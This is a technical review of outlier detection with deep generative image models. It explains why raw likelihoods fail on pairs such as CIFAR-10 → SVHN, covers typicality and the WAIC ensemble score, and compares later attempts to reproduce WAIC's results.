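# Outlier scores from ensembles and summary statistics of deep generative models

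## Why does the likelihood of a single generative model fail to flag outliers?

Outlier detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a model's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, and all others are called outliers or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A neural network produces an output for any input of the right shape and size, often with high confidence, even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. A detector can keep such inputs from reaching the network or pass them to a person.

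One way to build an outlier detector is to start with a deep generative model, a neural network that learns to approximate the probability distribution its training data came from. Such a model can generate new examples, and many can also compute the probability density at a given input. The logarithm of that density is the input's log-likelihood, measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. These models are appealing largely because training needs neither labels nor examples of outliers, and nobody can list every kind of outlier in advance.

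Using density to flag outliers is older than deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) was concerned with industrial users who could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine service, and tested a novelty measure on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The rule associated with this work is to fit a density to the training data, choose a threshold, and distrust any input whose density falls below it. Panelists at a 2017 workshop on approximate Bayesian inference were still proposing this rule for deep models.

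### How a model arrives at a log-likelihood

The generative models discussed here are trained to raise the average log-likelihood of the training examples. This objective does not include outliers, and their density falls only indirectly, because the total probability must stay at one. Model families differ mainly in how they make the log-likelihood computable.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, consists of two networks. An encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short code z, and a decoder turns a code back into a distribution p(x|z) over inputs. The exact log-likelihood would require an integral over every possible code, which is out of reach, so the VAE settles for a lower bound:

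log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is taken over codes drawn from the encoder, and it is high when the decoder reconstructs the input well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior p(z), typically a standard Gaussian, so it penalizes codes that are unusual under the prior. The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior over codes.

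A normalizing flow avoids the approximation. It is an invertible network that maps an input x to a point z with the same number of dimensions, and training pushes the mapped data towards standard Gaussian noise. Because no information disappears on the way, the log-likelihood is exact:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

Here log p(z) is the Gaussian log-density of the mapped point. The other term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x, which is needed because density is probability per unit of volume. Determinants of large matrices generally take a lot of computation, so *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) builds its flow from layers whose determinants are easy to compute. The most important of these layers shifts and rescales half of the channels by amounts computed from the other half. Most of the results that follow use Glow. Newer continuous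 flows replace the stack of layers with a differential equation that carries noise to data, and researchers often train them with flow matching.

Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN also give an exact log-likelihood, because they predict each pixel from the ones before it and add up the log-probabilities.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

The tests use small public image collections:

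- **CIFAR-10**: 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, among them dogs, horses and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same format and 100 classes.
- **SVHN**: 32×32 colour images of house numbers from Google Street View.
- **CelebA**: more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, shrunk to 32×32 for comparison with the other sets.
- **ImageNet**: a large collection of photographs, again in a shrunken version.
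- **MNIST**: handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, in greyscale.
- **Fashion-MNIST**: thumbnails of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

The notation A → B means the model trains on dataset A and must flag images from dataset B. In CIFAR-10 → SVHN, for example, a model trained only on images of animals and vehicles must flag images of house numbers, a task a person would find trivial.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed its log-likelihood on held-out images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. A 32×32 colour image contains 3,072 values, so the average log-likelihood was about 2,290 nats per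 image higher for SVHN, which the model was not trained on. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST also assigned higher likelihood to a different dataset, averaging 2.958 on its own test images and 1.833 on MNIST digits.

Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards high likelihood, so a few unusual images do not explain the gap in these averages. The gap persisted throughout training, so early stopping would not remove it. A PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way. Glow also showed the effect when trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, and to a lesser extent when trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10. Images of one constant colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

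Two other groups made the central finding at about the same time. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, saw it in PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, saw it in Glow.

### Putting a number on the failure

Researchers usually compare outlier detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting half. When the detector uses the raw likelihood, the outlier score is the negative log-likelihood.

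Suppose a detector gives four in-distribution images the scores 3, 5, 6 and 8, and gives two outliers the scores 2 and 4. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one outlier and one in-distribution image in which the outlier scores higher. This happens in only one of the eight pairs, where the outlier scores 4 and the in-distribution image scores 3, so the AUROC is 0.125. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

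An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the score separates the two groups very well but ranks them backwards. In the example, reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.875.

On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, Choi and colleagues measured 0.075 for a single Glow. Eight years later, the problem persists in better generative models. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a modern flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and obtained 0.105 on the same pair (95% confidence interval 0.100 to 0.110).

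| Pair | Model | AUROC of the raw log-likelihood | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Flow matching | 0.105 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| CelebA → SVHN | Flow matching | 0.179 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | Choi and colleagues |
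| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | Flow matching | 0.496 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Flow matching | 0.980 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → Gaussian noise | Glow | 1.000 | Choi and colleagues |

Reversing the sign of the score would not solve the problem, because whoever deploys a detector does not know in advance which kind of outlier will appear. Treating high likelihood as suspicious would work well on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, but the bottom rows show that it would score 0.020 on SVHN → CIFAR-10 and miss random noise.

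The VAE's 0.423 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST is a milder failure, which Choi and colleagues traced to the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error that makes up most of the score. Their VAE reconstructed clothing properly and turned digits into barely recognisable smudges, yet this error was similar for both datasets.

The problem also occurs outside photographs. Cao, Lu and Svendsen (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found it in continuous flows for speech synthesis while trying to detect mispronounced phonemes. Recent authors call it the "likelihood paradox", and researchers are still proposing fixes. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) covers ten dataset pairs, including both pairs where the raw likelihood fails and pairs where it already works.

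### The densest point is not where the samples are

Distinguishing density from probability resolves part of the paradox. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions, regions differ so much in volume that the densest one can contain almost no probability.

A point can have a higher density than practically every sample from a distribution and still be an outlier. In the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the distribution to which Glow should map CIFAR-10, the density is highest at the origin, and the log-density at distance r is r²/2 nats below that peak. A sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squared Gaussian values, each of which averages 1, so the sum averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. The distance itself is therefore close to √3072, or 55.4, and practically every sample lies between 53 and 58. The log-density there is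 about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin, yet samples practically never fall near the origin. This is because the volume available at distance r grows in proportion to r to the power 3,071, and out to a radius of about 55.4 this growth outweighs the falling density.

Nalisnick et al. (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrated this failure with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density of any image, but samples from the Gaussian never look like it.

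The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Its definition comes from information theory and compares an input's negative log-likelihood with the entropy H, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the distribution's own samples. A single input x belongs to the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions the left side works out to ½|d − r²|. That is zero at a distance of √d and 1,536 at the origin when d is 3,072. So an input can fail the condition by being too likely as well as by being too unlikely, and the old one-sided threshold catches only the unlikely ones. Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no earlier method that flagged inputs for abnormally high density.

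There is some evidence that deep models behave like the Gaussian. Researchers found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN images high likelihood, but house numbers don't appear among its samples. On their Fashion-MNIST model, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried, but the model never generated one.

The picture does not carry over neatly to Glow. In the Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues examined in 2018, the Gaussian term, log p(z), was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, and SVHN's higher likelihood came from the volume term. If SVHN images simply landed nearer the origin, the Gaussian term should have been higher for them. In the Glow that Choi and colleagues trained, SVHN images did land inside the shell of CIFAR-10 images, but the average distances from the origin for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA all lay between 42 and 54, short of the theoretical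 55.4. Researchers still dispute whether typicality or error in the fitted model is the main cause.

### Which foreign images get the high scores?

The typical set explains how an image can have high density and still be rare. It doesn't explain why a model trained on images of animals and vehicles assigns high density to images of house numbers.

The 2018 paper contains a partial answer. Suspecting the volume term, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every input. SVHN still came out ahead. This simpler model has the advantage that one can analyse it on paper. Let q be the foreign distribution and p* the training distribution, and suppose that both have the same mean. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around that mean gives

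average log-likelihood under q − average under p* ≈ ½ Tr[C(Σq − Σp*)]

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density and Σ stands for the covariance of each dataset. With Gaussian noise at the other end of the flow, the curvature is negative. A dataset with less variance than the training data then receives a higher likelihood. SVHN has almost the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in every colour channel: 49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1. In the authors' phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The same reasoning predicts that fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it does.

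The authors call the expansion crude, and it strictly applies only to the constant-volume model, not to the ordinary Glow with its rescaling layers. It does match the order of the likelihoods they measured on ImageNet → SVHN and ImageNet → CIFAR-10, and the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A textbook-style review, *Machine Learning* (2025), gives a related account in which low-variance directions in the data dominate a flow's likelihood. Other work has linked high likelihood to the visual simplicity of an image.

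### Two ways to repair the score

One remedy is to change the training. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their PixelCNN++ on a large, varied collection of web images, with a penalty whenever the model did not assign these images clearly lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 → SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758. However, this method requires a set of stand-in outliers for training, which gives up the main attraction of the generative approach.

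Other fixes keep the training objective and change only how the outlier score uses the trained models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that many of them still reduce an input to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. This report covers two families of these fixes.

One approach trains the same model several times from different random starting points and compares the resulting log-likelihoods. Averaging alone helps little. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models and found the preference for SVHN nearly unchanged, as their variance argument predicts, since it holds for any parameter values. The WAIC score, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2018, therefore also subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across the models, on the theory that the log-likelihoods will vary most for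 outliers.

The other family computes several statistics from a single model, such as the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood, and measures how common an input's values for these statistics are among the training data. Density of states estimation (DoSE), published in 2020, is the best-known method of this kind.

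## How does the WAIC score use an ensemble of generative models?

The WAIC score takes its name and most of its formula from the widely applicable information criterion, also called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. Sumio Watanabe devised the criterion to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source as its training data. Choi and colleagues adapted it to test whether a single input comes from that source.

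### What the original criterion estimates

A Bayesian analysis uses a distribution over a model's parameters θ instead of a single best value. It starts with a prior distribution and updates it on the training data to get a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to parameter values that fit the data. It then computes the density of a new point x by averaging p(x|θ) over the posterior.

The natural measure of such a model is the average log-density it gives to fresh data. Often only the training data is available, and the average log-density there overestimates this measure because the posterior was fitted to the same points. One option is to hold some data back and refit. Another is to subtract a correction. The best-known correction, from Akaike in 1973, subtracts the number of fitted parameters from the log-likelihood of the training data. The theory behind this count doesn't hold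 for neural networks, because many parameter settings can produce the same distribution. Watanabe calls models with this property singular.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, used a correction that comes from the posterior itself. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, write the criterion for n training points as

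WAIC = Σᵢ log E_θ[p(xᵢ|θ)] − Σᵢ Var_θ[log p(xᵢ|θ)]

where E_θ and Var_θ are the mean and variance over the posterior. Watanabe's own version is a loss, so it has the opposite sign, and it averages over the points instead of summing. The first sum measures how well the model fits the training data. The second is the penalty. In simple models with plenty of data, the penalty is on average equal to the number of parameters, so statisticians read it as an effective number of parameters.

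Watanabe proved that WAIC matches the expected loss on new data, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n, even for singular models. For large n, it also agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model n times and each time predicts the one point left out. He illustrated the theory with a tiny neural network and 200 training points, representing each posterior by 2,000 sampled parameter settings.

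### Why the penalty is a variance

Leaving out a training point shows where the variance comes from. Under Bayes' rule, removing the point xᵢ from the training data divides the weight of every parameter setting θ by p(xᵢ|θ). Settings that fit xᵢ well lose weight relative to the others, so the average log-likelihood of xᵢ falls. If all settings give xᵢ the same density, the reweighting changes nothing. The more they differ, the further the average falls, and to leading order the fall equals the variance:

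average of log p(xᵢ|θ) without xᵢ ≈ E_θ[log p(xᵢ|θ)] − Var_θ[log p(xᵢ|θ)]

If two equally weighted settings give a training point log-likelihoods of −1.9 and −2.1, the mean is −2.0 and the variance is 0.01, so the formula gives −2.01. Exact reweighting gives −2.010.

The right-hand side is already the WAIC score, applied to a training point. Its first term is the mean of the log-densities, whereas the 2010 criterion uses the log of the mean density. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, had given a criterion for each case. One estimates the Bayes loss, which is the loss from predicting with the averaged density. The other estimates the Gibbs loss, which is the average loss from predicting with a single parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior. The score of Choi and colleagues corresponds to the Gibbs version.

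### From a training set to one new input

The score first appeared in a draft by two of the three authors, Choi and Jang (2018), in *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*. Alemi joined them for the revised version, *WAIC, but Why?*. For any input x the formula is

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

A detector flags x when its WAIC score is low. Instead of using posterior samples, the authors train five copies of the same model from different random starting points and take the mean and variance of the five log-likelihoods. They chose separate training runs over an approximation that needs less compute and switches off random parts of one network, following earlier work on ensembles of classifiers.

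Watanabe's guarantees do not hold for a single input. Criteria of this kind are right only on average, and Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, caution that the correction may be wrong in any given case. The WAIC score also uses only one term of the variance penalty, which they say is stable because it sums over many data points.

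More importantly, the penalty is meant to undo the effect of training on xᵢ, but the models have never trained on a new input x. Taken literally, the formula estimates how likely x would be if the ensemble unlearned it once.

The variance may still help because a likelihood model is itself a neural network and, as Choi and Jang point out, can fail on unfamiliar inputs as badly as a classifier can. Training pushes all five models towards similar log-likelihoods for images like the training set, but the training objective doesn't fix the value for house numbers (SVHN). Each model may therefore be wrong in a different way, and the variance of the five values would reveal the error. Averaging five Glow models barely reduced their tendency to assign SVHN high likelihoods, so the score has to depend almost entirely on the variance.

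### A worked example

Suppose five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 each compute the log-likelihood of two images. For a held-out CIFAR-10 photograph, the five values have a mean of −7,240 nats and a standard deviation of 10 nats. For an SVHN image of a house number, the mean is −5,000 nats and the standard deviation is 60 nats. These figures are invented, but the means correspond to 3.40 and 2.35 bits per dimension, close to the averages Nalisnick and colleagues measured for the two datasets.

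- Photograph: −7,240 − 10² = −7,340
- House number: −5,000 − 60² = −8,600

The house number's log-likelihood is 2,240 nats higher, so it looks like the more ordinary image on likelihood alone. Its variance of 3,600 outweighs this difference, so its WAIC is lower and the detector flags it.

The house number scores below −7,340 only if the variance of its log-likelihood across the models exceeds 2,340, which means a standard deviation above about 48 nats. With a standard deviation of 40 nats, it would score −6,600, and the detector would rank it as more normal than the photograph.

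Five models also give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the log-likelihoods of the house number followed a Gaussian with a true standard deviation of 60 nats, the usual variance estimate from five models would fall below 2,340 about 37% of the time. WAIC would then fail to flag the image, even though the true variance of 3,600 is large enough to flag it.

### The ranking depends on the unit

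The mean log-likelihood is in nats and the variance is in squared nats, so changing the unit changes their relative weight in the score. For a 32×32 colour image, converting nats to bits per dimension divides the mean by 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,129, and the variance by the square of that.

| Unit of the log-likelihood | Score of the photograph | Score of the house number | Standard deviation needed to catch the house number |
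|---|---|---|---|
| Nats | −7,340 | −8,600 | 48 nats |
| Bits | −10,653 | −14,706 | 41 nats |
| Bits per dimension | −3.400 | −2.349 | 2,184 nats |

In bits per dimension, the variance for the house number is about 0.0008, while the mean is −2.348. The variance term is so small that the score ranks the images in the same wrong order as the raw likelihood. Someone who computes WAIC from the bits-per-dimension values that a typical Glow program prints could therefore conclude that the method does nothing.

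Multiplying all log-likelihoods by a positive constant c gives the same ranking as the score "mean minus c times variance" in the original unit, so the choice of unit determines how much weight the score gives to disagreement between models. Image size has a similar effect. If an image has four times as many pixels and each model's log-likelihood per pixel stays the same, the gap between the means grows fourfold and the variances grow sixteenfold. The outlier with a standard deviation of 40 nats, which went undetected at 32×32, would be detected at 64×64.

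Watanabe's theory does give a reason to use nats, because its reweighting argument works with natural logarithms. But the argument requires small variances. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found the penalty unreliable when the variance for any single data point exceeded 0.4. The variances in the worked example, 100 and 3,600, are far above that.

The approximation behind the formula fails when the variance is that large. If two models give the house number −4,940 and −5,060 nats, the mean is −5,000 and the variance is 3,600, so the formula puts the log-likelihood after unlearning at −8,600. Exact reweighting moves practically all the weight to the worse model and gives −5,060, and no reweighting of these two models could give a lower value. The theory therefore doesn't justify giving the variance a weight of exactly one here. The weight is in effect a tuning parameter, set arbitrarily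 by the choice of unit.

### A Gaussian test in which the score should fail

Choi and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a Gaussian distribution to test whether WAIC deals with the problem of the typical set. They found that WAIC is highest at the origin, where samples practically never occur, and falls steadily with distance from it. WAIC therefore cannot flag a point for having too high a density.

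A short calculation shows why the variance does not help. Suppose the true distribution is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and each model in the ensemble estimates its centre from its own n samples. For a point at distance r from the origin, the log-likelihoods have a mean of −r²/2 and a variance of r²/n, leaving out terms that do not depend on r. The score is therefore

WAIC = constant − r² (1/2 + 1/n)

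Both terms lower the WAIC score as r grows. The models' log-densities vary least at the origin, so the variance term makes the origin look even more normal than the density alone does.

The result changes only a little if the models also estimate the width of the Gaussian. Models with different widths assign different densities to the origin, which adds a variance of about d/(2n) to the log-density there. But the log-density is d/2 higher at the origin than at a typical sample, so the variance penalty offsets only 1/n of the difference, or 0.1% with 1,000 samples per model.

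Deep networks can disagree far more than well-fitted Gaussians do, so WAIC could still work on images despite this calculation. Any success must come from errors in the trained models, though. If the models had learned the training distribution well, they would disagree little, and WAIC would be close to the plain log-likelihood.

### What the ensembles achieved on images

The experiments went much better than the Gaussian test would suggest. These are the AUROC values that Choi and colleagues reported, with Glow as the model for CIFAR-10 and a VAE for Fashion-MNIST:

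| Pair | Single model | WAIC score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| CIFAR-10 → mirrored CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the pair of datasets that had become the standard example of the likelihood's failure, the likelihood had ranked the images almost completely in reverse, while WAIC separated them perfectly. The authors presented this as a puzzle, since a score built from likelihoods should not be able to account for the typical set. Their working hypothesis was that likelihood models make mistakes on images unlike their training data, and that separately trained models make different mistakes.

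House numbers get log-likelihoods roughly 2,300 nats higher than photographs on average. If the scores were in nats, the standard deviation across models on SVHN must have been around 48 nats or more for the variance penalty to outweigh this difference. That is 0.023 bits per dimension, under 1% of the log-likelihood. Ordinary differences between training runs could plausibly produce this much disagreement, as long as they affect house numbers more than photographs.

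By the same reasoning, the result is fragile, because more stable training could remove the disagreement. In the first draft, Choi and Jang reported that their ensemble of Glow models averaged about 3.5 bits per dimension on test images and that its samples did not resemble recognisable objects. They found it encouraging that such weak models could still detect outliers. But the detector may have worked because the models were weak. Bomatter and colleagues later found that the ensemble variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap when the ensemble consists of modern flow-matching models.

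The ensemble's improvement on the CIFAR-10 → CelebA pair depends heavily on the single model used for comparison. In the first draft, the single Glow reached an AUROC of 0.997 and the ensemble reached 0.999. In the final version, the single model's AUROC is 0.756.

An AUROC of 0.50 on mirrored photographs is arguably correct, because a dog facing left is as natural as a dog facing right. Upside-down photographs are a better test of whether a model has learned what its images contain, because upside-down trucks are rare in CIFAR-10. On these, the first draft reported an AUROC of 0.506 for the single model and 0.504 for WAIC, so neither the likelihood nor the disagreement between models distinguishes upside-down photographs from upright ones. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, the ensemble raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.938 to 0.956.

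One test in the draft suits an ensemble particularly well. Choi and Jang altered images of random noise step by step to raise their likelihood under one model in the ensemble. That model then always assigned the altered noise a higher likelihood than real data, for an AUROC of 0. The WAIC score reached 1.00 with models trained on MNIST and 0.993 with models trained on Fashion-MNIST, because the altered noise did not have high likelihood under the other four models. They conceded that a determined search against the whole ensemble could probably find inputs with both high likelihood and low variance.

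They also tried ensembles of discriminators from generative adversarial networks, and a set of credit card transactions.

### Retraining the VAE after poor results

Not all of the first results were good. On Fashion-MNIST, the original VAE ensemble did worse than a single VAE in every test except the one with altered noise. The draft also listed the result of using only part of the VAE's objective, the KL term, which researchers call the rate:

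| Outliers for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST | Single VAE | WAIC score | Rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.404 | 0.142 | 0.971 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.977 |
| notMNIST (letters in varied typefaces) | 0.953 | 0.809 | 0.997 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.892 |

The noise rows show how the method fails when its central assumption is false. A single VAE gave noise images a far lower likelihood than clothing, and so detected them perfectly. But the likelihoods from the five VAEs varied little for the noise and much more for the clothing. Subtracting the variance completely reversed the ranking, so that the clothing scored below the noise. Choi and Jang put the log-likelihood of the clothing images at around −230 nats and that of the noise at −300 or lower. For the ranking to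 flip, the variance for clothing must have exceeded the variance for noise by at least about 70, which takes a standard deviation of only 8 or 9 nats. Choi and Jang suspected that retraining the same architecture from a new random start does not make the models different enough.

Their repair acted on the VAE itself. The VAE's training objective, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, is a sum of two costs. The distortion is −E[log p(x|z)], the cost of reconstructing the input from its code. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it is simply a scaled squared error between the pixels. The rate is KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), which measures how much information about the input the code carries beyond what the prior already provides. A variant of the VAE, the β-VAE, weights the two:

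loss = distortion + β × rate

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. A smaller β reduces the penalty on information in the code, so the model stores more of it and reconstructs its inputs more faithfully. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) treats β as the setting that determines a model's position on the trade-off curve between rate and distortion.

Models with the same total can behave differently. A VAE with a distortion of 210 nats and a rate of 20 gets the same bound on the log-likelihood as one with a distortion of 228 and a rate of 2, but the second barely uses its code. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi and colleagues (2017) showed that changing β in a fixed architecture moves a model smoothly between reconstructing inputs almost perfectly and having a decoder that ignores the code, a failure called posterior collapse. When they trained 12 architectures with β = 1, only one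 learned a code that captured the meaning of the image. They urged researchers to report rate and distortion separately.

In their draft, Choi and Jang blamed posterior collapse for the poor results on Fashion-MNIST and suggested a β-VAE as an easy fix. In the final paper, they put more weight on the distortion, which barely differs between clothing and digits. They retrained the ensemble with β = 0.1, and the WAIC score's AUROC on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST rose from 0.142 in the draft to 0.766. The single-model AUROC rose only from 0.404 to 0.423. This suggests that retraining mainly changed where the five models disagree and did little to correct the likelihood.

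Even so, 0.766 is well below the 0.971 that the original VAE's rate reached on the same pair. The rate requires one model, while WAIC requires five. It comes from the same computation as the likelihood but leaves out the distortion.

The authors also changed β after seeing the detector fail on particular outliers. That is a reasonable way to diagnose a model, but it uses information about outliers that is not supposed to be available when building a detector. Someone who trains a VAE only on clothing, with no outliers to test on, would have no reason to prefer β = 0.1 to β = 1, and with β = 1 the ensemble ranked every noise image as more normal than clothing.

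## Has the WAIC result been reproduced?

Three later groups failed to reproduce WAIC's perfect 2018 score on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the dataset pair that made the method known. A fourth group came close, but with a different kind of model. All four trained ensembles of five models, the same size as the original.

### Two failures with Glow

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues tried WAIC as a possible competitor to their typicality test. They trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and plotted the WAIC scores of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In the 2018 paper, SVHN had scored lower than CIFAR-10, and its scores had been more spread out. In the new plot, the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or lay above them, so WAIC could not identify SVHN as the outlier set. The group did not report an AUROC for WAIC and left it out of their comparison.

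The new models' training differed from the original in two known ways. Choi and colleagues used the Adam optimiser and stopped training early based on results on held-out data. The new models used RMSProp and trained for a fixed 100,000 steps. Neither difference affected the result.

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) made the next attempt, using WAIC as a baseline for its new method, DoSE. Alexander Alemi co-wrote both this paper and the WAIC paper, so a misreading of the method is unlikely. The group used Nalisnick's Glow architecture and trained five models per dataset for 250 passes through the data, with a penalty on large weights to keep the models from memorising their training images. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, a single Glow had an AUROC of 0.064 and WAIC had an AUROC of 0.143.

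The paper's discussion gives WAIC's AUROC on this pair as 0.06, but its results table gives a higher value. The 0.06 is probably a mistake, since it matches the table's value for the raw likelihood. With either number, WAIC ranks most house numbers as more normal than most photographs.

Morningstar and colleagues attributed the failure to WAIC not measuring typicality, which means it can miss outliers with unusually high likelihood. The Gaussian calculation in the WAIC paper supports this explanation, but it doesn't explain why the score succeeded earlier.

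Their other results show that the variance did carry some information. For the models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, WAIC beat the raw likelihood on all eight pairs in which the outliers came from another image collection. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and ImageNet as the outliers, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.794 to 0.870. For the models trained on SVHN, the raw likelihood was already almost perfect, and WAIC did worse on all four such pairs. Over the whole benchmark, WAIC's average rank among the competing methods was 3.06, worse than the 2.2 of a single model's raw likelihood.

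### Flow matching: the variances overlap

Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with flow-matching models. They trained five models per dataset from different starting points, for 500,000 steps each, and kept the version of each with the lowest loss on held-out data. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, WAIC scored 0.332 and the raw likelihood scored 0.105. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, WAIC scored 0.745, below the raw likelihood's 0.980.

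To find out why, Bomatter and colleagues looked at the two parts of the score separately for the ensemble trained on CIFAR-10. For WAIC to work, the log-likelihoods of the five models have to vary more for house numbers than for photographs, but they did not. The distributions of the variance for the two datasets overlapped heavily, so this variance is little help in telling which dataset an image came from.

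This diagnosis also explains the odd pattern in their results. If the variance has nothing to do with the source of an image, subtracting it amounts to adding random noise to the log-likelihood. Noise pulls the AUROC towards 0.5, raising it for reversed rankings and lowering it for good ones. Five of the six pairs they tested moved towards 0.5, and the sixth, CIFAR-10 → CelebA, started near 0.5 and fell from 0.496 to 0.450. The rise from 0.105 to 0.332 is therefore poor evidence that the ensemble detects anything. The mean AUROC over the six pairs was 0.55 for WAIC and 0.58 for the raw likelihood.

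### A success with VAEs

In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a new VAE-based detector with older methods, including WAIC with five VAEs. Each VAE had a code of 200 numbers and was trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, WAIC scored 0.943, against 0.249 for a single VAE. On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, it scored 0.866, against 0.235 for a single VAE, and did better than the 0.766 reported in the original paper.

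Noise cannot explain these gains, because it would not normally raise an AUROC from well below 0.5 to well above it. The variance in these ensembles must have been clearly larger for the outliers.

The result holds up less well on similar pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and the same house numbers as outliers, WAIC reached only 0.659, although CIFAR-100, like CIFAR-10, consists of photographs of everyday things in the same format. With CelebA as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it reached 0.455, which is below chance. Li and colleagues tested five pairs on which the likelihood is known to fail and five in which the roles are roughly reversed. WAIC did better than the likelihood on all five pairs in the first group, but in the second it did worse on four and tied on one.

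### The numbers side by side

Each cell gives the AUROC of the raw likelihood, then the AUROC of WAIC. A dash means there is no result for that pair.

| Pair | Choi and colleagues | Morningstar and colleagues | Bomatter and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models (five of each) | Glow; VAE for Fashion-MNIST | Glow; VAE for Fashion-MNIST | Flow matching | VAE |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.075 / 1.00 | 0.064 / 0.143 | 0.105 / 0.332 | 0.249 / 0.943 |
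| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.756 / 0.997 | 0.914 / 0.928 | 0.496 / 0.450 | 0.572 / 0.545 |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.423 / 0.766 | 0.931 / 0.950 | – | 0.235 / 0.866 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | – | 0.990 / 0.802 | 0.980 / 0.745 | 0.999 / 0.969 |
| CelebA → SVHN | – | 0.008 / 0.139 | 0.179 / 0.449 | – |
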